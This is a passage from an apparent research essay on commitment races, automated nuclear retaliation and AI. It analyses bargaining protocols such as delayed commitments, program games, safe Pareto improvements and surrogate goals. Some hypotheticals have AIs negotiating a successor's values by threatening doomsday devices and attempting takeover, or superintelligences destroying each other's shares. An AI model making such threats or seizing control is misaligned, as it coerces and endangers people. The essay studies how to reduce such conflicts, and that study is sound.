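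On this account, the 1983 alarm could not have started a war by itself, even with Perimeter in its automatic mode, because Perimeter also had to detect explosions before launching. But the machine in the British survey was designed to launch when early-warning systems detected an attack, so a false alarm like the one in 1983 might have been enough to set it off. How dangerous a machine is therefore depends heavily on what triggers it, whether or not its owner is in a race.

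Waiting for explosions is a safer trigger but not perfect. RAND lists three main ways a nuclear war might start inadvertently, and one is Perimeter falsely indicating an attack. People can also give a machine biased information. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears, and its bias contributed to the Soviet decision to raise the readiness of nuclear forces during a NATO exercise in 1983.

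### Wars that a restraint commitment could prevent

States can also go to war because one of them can't make a commitment. In a 1995 article, Fearon argued that two states might fight even though both would prefer a settlement, if one of them could not commit to keeping it. The political scientist Robert Powell developed this argument in 2006, showing that a large and rapid shift in power could lead to war even if each state knew everything about the other's strength and intentions.

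For example, suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and A will soon have AI powerful enough to take all of it. If B attacks now, each side has an even chance of winning everything, but each loses 20 in the war, so each expects 30. A would rather promise B 40 and keep 60, which is better for both than war. But once A has the AI, it will have no reason to keep the promise. B expects to get nothing if it waits, so it attacks.

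If A could bind itself to the promise, there would be no war. A would only need to promise B slightly more than 30, and could keep almost 70. A therefore gains a lot from being able to commit, but it has no reason to commit before B does, because only A will be in a position to break its word.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives a possible historical example. Some scholars think that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power was a major cause of the First World War. If Russia had been able to commit to not expanding its influence, Germany might have had less reason to fight.

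Patell and Guest propose American restraint as a way to prevent this kind of war, and they note that analysts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. They also give two reasons why restraint is hard to promise. One is that a penalty that seems large today may be too small once AI has made the United States much more powerful. In the example, A gains 40 by breaking its promise, so a penalty of 50 would deter it. If AI made the prize ten times as valuable, A would gain 400, and the same penalty would be far too small.

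The other reason is that intentions change. A rival might trust the current American government but fear a later one, or expect that any government would become more aggressive once it had overwhelming power. Automation could help, because software that refuses to attack other states would keep refusing after an election. One option Patell and Guest propose is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of AI models. But the software would reassure rivals only if they believed that a much more powerful United States could not replace it.

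The commitment might not have to be perfect. Suppose B expects to keep 50 unless A uses its AI to take everything. Attacking would then be better for B only if it thought this was more than 40% likely. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that AI can give such an advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would want to use it to destroy its rivals. If B thought there was a 70% chance that each of these three things was true, the overall chance would be about 34%, and B would not attack. If B were certain of the first two, the overall chance would be 70%, and the United States would have to reduce it below 40% by showing restraint.

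Being able to commit helps prevent this kind of war. A ban on all irrevocable commitments would end the race to threaten, but it could also rule out the one promise that would make it safe for B to wait. Premise 5 leaves this out because it covers only the harm that binding commitments do.

### If people carried out the commitments

Races to commit make clashes more frequent, and automation makes those clashes more likely to end in disaster. The races would continue without machines, because governments can still make public demands that would be humiliating to abandon. When such demands clash, someone can usually back down at some loss, as the Indian government did in its dispute with Anna Hazare. If the demands are instead enforced by machines that nobody can stop, neither side can back down.

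Extortion would often be harder. Schwartz and Horowitz describe research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful beyond self-defence and concluded that targets rarely believe a leader would start a nuclear war to gain something. A machine could make such threats more believable, so extortion may depend more on automation than on the race. The evidence from the MPs is mixed, since they became less willing to defy Russia but didn't think the automated threat was more likely to be real.

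Human commanders can do some of what automated systems do. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions were much the same. Blair called the American arrangement a version of the doomsday machine with "less technical gadgetry". An enemy might suspect that some commanders would refuse to give the order, but it could hardly count on all of them refusing.

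Having people in charge does not always prevent mistakes either. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Petrov, by contrast, had reasons to distrust his system, and higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm. A person with one minute and no other source of information may add little protection.

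The danger of preventive war would remain, and could be greater without machines. Rivals might have less reason to hold off attacking if they had to rely on the word of successive American governments than if software limited what any government could do.

### Whether hurry makes the other harms worse

A defender of premise 5 could reply that a race makes false alarms more likely, even if they can happen without one. Rivals in a hurry may not test their machines properly, and a state that sees its rival build one may build another in response.

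Suppose that a well-tested machine has a 1% chance of going off by mistake each year, and that a hastily built one has a 2% chance. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one within 30 years is:

| | Well tested | Built in haste |
|---|---|---|
| **One machine** | 26% | 45% |
| **Two machines** | 45% | 70% |

With these numbers, a race that led to two hastily built machines would raise the risk from 26% to 70%. The reply is therefore serious, because the race could account for more than half of the danger from false alarms. But two states might each want a machine to deter an attack, even if neither gained by having it first. If they took their time building them, the risk would still be 45%. Even the 26% risk from a single well-tested machine would be intolerable if a mistake meant nuclear war.

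Haste is more dangerous when nobody can change the machine afterwards. A state can normally correct flawed software after releasing it, but an irrevocable commitment may keep its flaws for as long as it lasts. Allowing corrections would make the machine safer, but a rival might suspect that the owner could also use them to cancel the threat.

Competition can also remove the people who would catch mistakes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Traders use such algorithms partly because their competitors do, and the algorithms act too quickly for people to supervise each decision. Trading could be paused and the market could recover, but a nuclear launch allows no pause or recovery.

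The Soviet experience offers some support for taking time. Podvig describes how designers worked out the command procedures deliberately, considering questions such as how many people should take part in a decision. They aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. Yet the satellite system produced the alarm of 1983, and the main protection against it was the decision to wait for explosions.

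More time would not solve every problem with testing. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that an AI system would have very little data on nuclear war to learn from. Leaders may also fail to ask for enough testing, even when no rival is rushing them. The MPs in the survey were under no such pressure, and they did not think that automation made an accidental launch more likely.

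## Rules that remove the advantage of going first

If rivals race because the first commitment wins, a rule that made the order irrelevant would remove their reason to hurry. A good rule should also allow commitments to restraint, since banning all binding commitments could make preventive war more likely. Researchers have proposed delaying when commitments bind, making commitments depend on each other, requiring everyone's consent, and making conflict less destructive without changing what anyone demands.

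None of these rules makes a machine less likely to act on a false alarm, because they govern how parties commit and don't change what triggers the machine.

### A delay before commitments bind

In a protocol called Boomerang, parties register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that timestamps them. Each commitment becomes binding after a fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it before then. It is as if a driver in Chicken threw out his steering wheel and it flew back once, so that he could either catch it or let it go for good.

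Suppose that Alice and Bob each get 10 for going straight while the other swerves, −20 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −100 for a crash. With a delay of one minute, a round could go like this:

1. Alice registers a commitment to go straight.
2. One second later Bob, who hasn't noticed, registers the same commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would now crash.
3. During the next minute, both learn that their commitments clash and that Alice was first. Each sends the system a final decision in a sealed form that nobody else can read. Bob may make his decision depend on Alice's, because his commitment binds later, but Alice may not make hers depend on his.
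4. Alice decides to keep her commitment. Bob decides to withdraw his if Alice keeps hers.
5. After the deadlines, both reveal their decisions. Alice goes straight and Bob swerves.

Bob loses nothing by making his decision conditional. If Alice keeps her commitment, he gets −20 instead of −100, and if she withdraws it, he gets 10 either way. Alice can foresee this, so she can keep her commitment fairly safely.

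The delay would achieve little if the drivers could show each other their final decisions early. Bob could prove that he would go straight whatever Alice did, and Alice would then do better to withdraw. Each would therefore race to reveal a decision before the other. Sealing the decisions is meant to prevent this, but Bob could still tell Alice what he had sent and prove it. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment, so Alice could cancel Bob's if he proved to her that he would go straight.

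Bob might get around this by publicly instructing a reliable agent to seal and send the decision for him. Alice would never learn enough to cancel the commitment, but she would have good reason to believe it. The protocol has no settled way to handle this.

Even if Boomerang works as intended, it softens the result of the race without removing the race itself. Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20 because the system records that she registered one second earlier. If the system instead drew lots among clashing commitments registered within the same minute, each driver's expected payoff would be −5, and registering a second earlier within that minute would give no advantage.

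The delay can also help parties correct hasty commitments. Bob might offer a deal in which both drivers stop, he publicly calls Alice the braver driver, and he pays her 1. Alice would then get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20. Another rule lets Alice withdraw her commitment on the condition that Bob's later commitment to this deal becomes final.

The delay has to be long enough for the parties to check each other's commitments. A one-minute delay doesn't help governments that need a day to discover that their commitments clash. No matter how long it is, the delay doesn't protect a victim of one-sided extortion, because an extortionist can register a threat and wait for the delay to end.

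### Commitments that depend on each other

Order would also stop mattering if both parties committed at the same time and each commitment could respond to the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) cites a 1984 example from the economist Preston McAfee. Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each submit a computer program that can read the other's. McAfee's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects.

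With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player has to trust the other or go first.

Commitments that depend on each other can easily contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices could satisfy both promises. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the other commitment rather than on the resulting action. Each shop's advertisement would have to determine a definite price for every advertisement the other might place.

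Their theorem shows that, with a rich enough set of such commitments, two players can reach, as an equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Each player can still play the original game without committing.

But many of these outcomes are unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can secure a payoff of 1 by defecting, so the possible equilibria include one where both players get 3. They also include one where B always cooperates and A cooperates only a third of the time, which gives A about 4.3 and B 1. The same equilibrium with the roles reversed is possible, and so is mutual defection. The players have to settle on one of these outcomes, and they will prefer different ones.

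They may fail even when each can read the other's program perfectly. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. There are three possible times, with these payoffs:

| | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Time 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Time 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Time 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **No agreement** | 0 | 0 |

The first assistant might expect the second to run a program that asks for time 2 but gives way to anyone who always insists on time 1. Its best reply is then to always insist on time 1. If the second assistant reasons the same way about the first, it always insists on time 2, and the owners never meet.

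If one player can commit before the other, players may again race to commit first. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studies players who commit in turn and can make their actions depend on what later players do. It proves that in two-player games, committing first is never worse than committing second. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who commits to rock will lose to paper, but one who commits to playing whatever beats the other's move will win.

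With three players, going first can be a disadvantage. Harrenstein and colleagues give an example in which two players have identical interests. One of them gets a payoff of 1 if it commits first, because it then has little power over the third player, and a payoff of 2 if its ally commits first and it commits last.

Mutually conditional commitments remove the race only if the parties have to submit them at the same time. Otherwise, the party that goes first can use the flexibility of conditional commitments to choose harsh terms. These commitments also don't protect a victim of extortion who can't make them.

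### Commitments that need everyone's consent

A contract binds nobody until all the parties have signed, so a party neither gains nor risks anything by signing a given contract first. The lack of risk could help rivals who are each waiting for the other to accept restraint.

One example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among American states. Its members promise to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, but only once enough states have joined. Until then, a state that joins early can keep awarding its votes as before. AI companies could similarly sign an agreement to pause that would take effect only when every major rival had signed, if antitrust law allowed it.

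A rule requiring consent for every binding commitment would also prevent some extortion. In the coin game, B would never agree to let A bind itself to annihilate them both. A's threat would then be empty, and B would keep the coin even if it could not commit to refusing. Rivals would presumably veto most machines aimed at them, leaving fewer that could act on a false alarm.

The rule would still allow restraint. In the earlier example of preventive war, both states would consent to the promise that prevents it.

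Requiring consent can reveal less about an agent than letting programs read each other. In the procedure from *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, an agent reveals the action it proposes for the current step, but not its code or what it would do in other situations.

The parties still have to agree on terms. Kalai and colleagues imagine an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They would be unlikely to pick the same contract without talking beforehand, but they probably would if they could talk, even though each prefers a different price.

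They could settle some disputes at random. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two people who both want something they can't divide, such as custody of a child. The one who gets it receives a payoff of 3 and the other receives 2, but both receive 0 if they can't agree. They sign a contract under which each submits the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first person wins, and otherwise the second does. Someone who picks a number at random has an even chance of winning whatever the other person does, and so has an expected payoff of 2.5.

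This works only if both parties accept equal chances. If either could bind itself, on its own, to sign only a contract that gave it nine tenths of the gains, the race would return. Requiring consent therefore removes the race and the extortion only if nobody can make a binding commitment alone. A ban on such commitments would be very hard to enforce against a state that could build a doomsday machine in secret. Requiring consent also gives a veto to any party that prefers the status quo, which is a serious obstacle when a treaty needs every nuclear power or every leading AI company.

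### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Suppose two countries would otherwise go to war over some territory. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the countries could hold a lottery, with each country's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. The countries would only have to agree on a less destructive way to settle their disagreement, not on a fair division.

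One way to do this is with a renegotiation program, which bargains as its owner originally intended but looks for a less harmful alternative if the result would be conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans as of April 2026, gives the example of two AIs, A and B, negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A's program demands a 50% share for A's values no matter what. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. If they submit these programs, A refuses and B triggers the device.

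Now suppose both add a renegotiation step. A still demands 50%, and B still demands 80%. But if each finds that the other's program also renegotiates, both propose trying to take over without doomsday devices. Since their proposals match, they do that instead. If either program doesn't renegotiate, the other behaves as it would have originally.

The AIs still fight, but less destructively, and neither has changed its demand. This distinguishes renegotiation from the escape clause in the earlier 60% example, which the Center thought a rival could exploit by demanding more. Demanding more from a renegotiating AI does not win a rival a larger share, because the AI fights rather than giving way.

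#### When each side would want to renegotiate

An improvement that benefits everyone is useful only if each party chooses to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied parties that submit programs at the same time, can read each other's code and maximise their expected payoffs. They assumed that nobody punishes a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. A party then loses nothing by adding the renegotiation step, because the outcome stays the same unless the other side proposes the same alternative, in which case both are at least as well off.

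But the parties may want different alternatives, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. This set can depend on what the other program would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap.

Under a similar assumption about punishment, each party can safely accept some alternatives that leave the other side no better off than if that side had given in completely, because accepting them doesn't reward stubbornness. Each party is therefore guaranteed at least what it would get in its least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no party can do better without another doing worse.

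For the two assistants, that means each gets at least 1, which they could get by meeting at time 3, instead of 0. In the original game of Chicken, each driver gets at least 1 instead of −10 when both would otherwise crash. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that the parties do not always have a reason to accept anything better than this minimum.

#### How a safety net can raise demands

Making conflict less harmful can tempt parties to demand more. In the symmetric equilibrium of the original Chicken game, each driver usually swerves and expects a payoff of about 2.7. If a safety net raised the payoff from a crash to 1 and the drivers didn't change their behaviour, each would expect about 3.0. But with the net, going straight is better than swerving if the other driver swerves, and no worse if he doesn't. Both may therefore always go straight and get 1 each, much less than they could expect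 without the net.

DiGiovanni's agenda discusses two conditions that might prevent this. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

An AI can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everyone only because it expects most others to renegotiate, when it would otherwise have demanded 50%. The agenda leaves open whether the second condition is necessary. The Chicken example suggests that the first condition alone is not enough to protect the drivers, since both might expect the net to be there and so go straight against everyone.

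Several other questions remain unsettled:

- The 2024 results assume that the parties choose their programs independently. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument survives without this assumption, but DiGiovanni wants to check it, because an agent that announces its commitment first may influence the others.
- Agents might judge each other by crude signs, such as whether they use safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder with those that do.
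- Each side has to verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances, as well as what it will do now. Otherwise it can't tell whether its willingness to renegotiate has led the other to demand more.
- The 2024 method offers a fallback too freely, so a party has little to lose by renegotiating aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks that making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but has not confirmed it formally.

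#### Promises that others can check afterwards

Some safe Pareto improvements may not require the parties to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens. One kind is disarmament, in which a party promises not to use certain options. Another is a "token game", in which the parties promise to act on the game's result and then announce moves that have no effect by themselves. For example, two states could fight a simulated war and divide the territory based on the outcome.

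*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) constructs a token game for a version of Chicken in which the players can also concede. The token game has the same strategic structure as ordinary Chicken but better payoffs, so the players can benefit without first working out how they would have played. But they need a way to make the result binding, since the loser of a simulated war might prefer to fight a real one. Detecting a broken promise helps only if someone can then penalise the player who broke it.

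#### Giving an extortionist a harmless target

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement can make extortion less harmful, even if only the extortionist can make threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to make an AI agent respond to threats against a substitute target exactly as it would to threats against what its owner values. An agent that guards important files might treat a threat to delete a worthless file as seriously as a threat to delete the important ones.

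If threatening the worthless file is slightly easier for the extortionist, he will do that instead. When the agent refuses and he carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing of value. But the agent still pays as often as before, so this reduces the damage from failed extortion without making extortion unprofitable. It also works only if the extortionist believes that the agent cares about the worthless file.

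Safe Pareto improvements don't remove the advantage of committing first. A party that could get a larger share by announcing its demand early still can, because renegotiation leaves its demand in place. Safe Pareto improvements may also create some time pressure. DiGiovanni warns that AIs or their developers might hastily make crude commitments that rule out renegotiation later, and that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. This is a reason to prepare early, but not necessarily before a rival does.

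### Smaller penalties for small clashes

Parties could also limit the damage by punishing excessive demands in proportion to their size. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) gives the example of two superintelligences that each demand 51% of a pie before seeing the other's demand. They start with half each. Each then destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. Both end up with 47%.

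Under the same rule, two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two demands of two thirds would leave both with nothing. Each side would therefore lose little from a small misjudgement, but large demands would still be dangerous.

The essay's author later found a possible flaw. An agent might do better by making an exception for rivals that had committed to extreme demands without knowing about the exception. But if agents did this, extreme demands could become advantageous again, and the race to commit first might return.

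### Getting rivals to accept the rules

A party can escape any of these rules if it can commit just as convincingly outside them. Boomerang would work best if commitments on the shared system were easier to make or more credible than commitments elsewhere, perhaps because everyone else already used it. Users could also penalise outside commitments, but each would rather leave that burden to the others. They would find it easier to agree on penalties for smart contracts, whose terms are definite, than for leaders who stake their reputations on vague public statements.

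A state that expects to be the first to commit has little reason to accept rules that take away its advantage. Rivals are more likely to accept them while each is unsure who will be ahead, as in Forethought's example of agreeing to share resources before an intelligence explosion. A state that is already ahead gives up less by renegotiating than by accepting such rules, because it can keep its demand and its lead while agreeing to a less destructive way of fighting.
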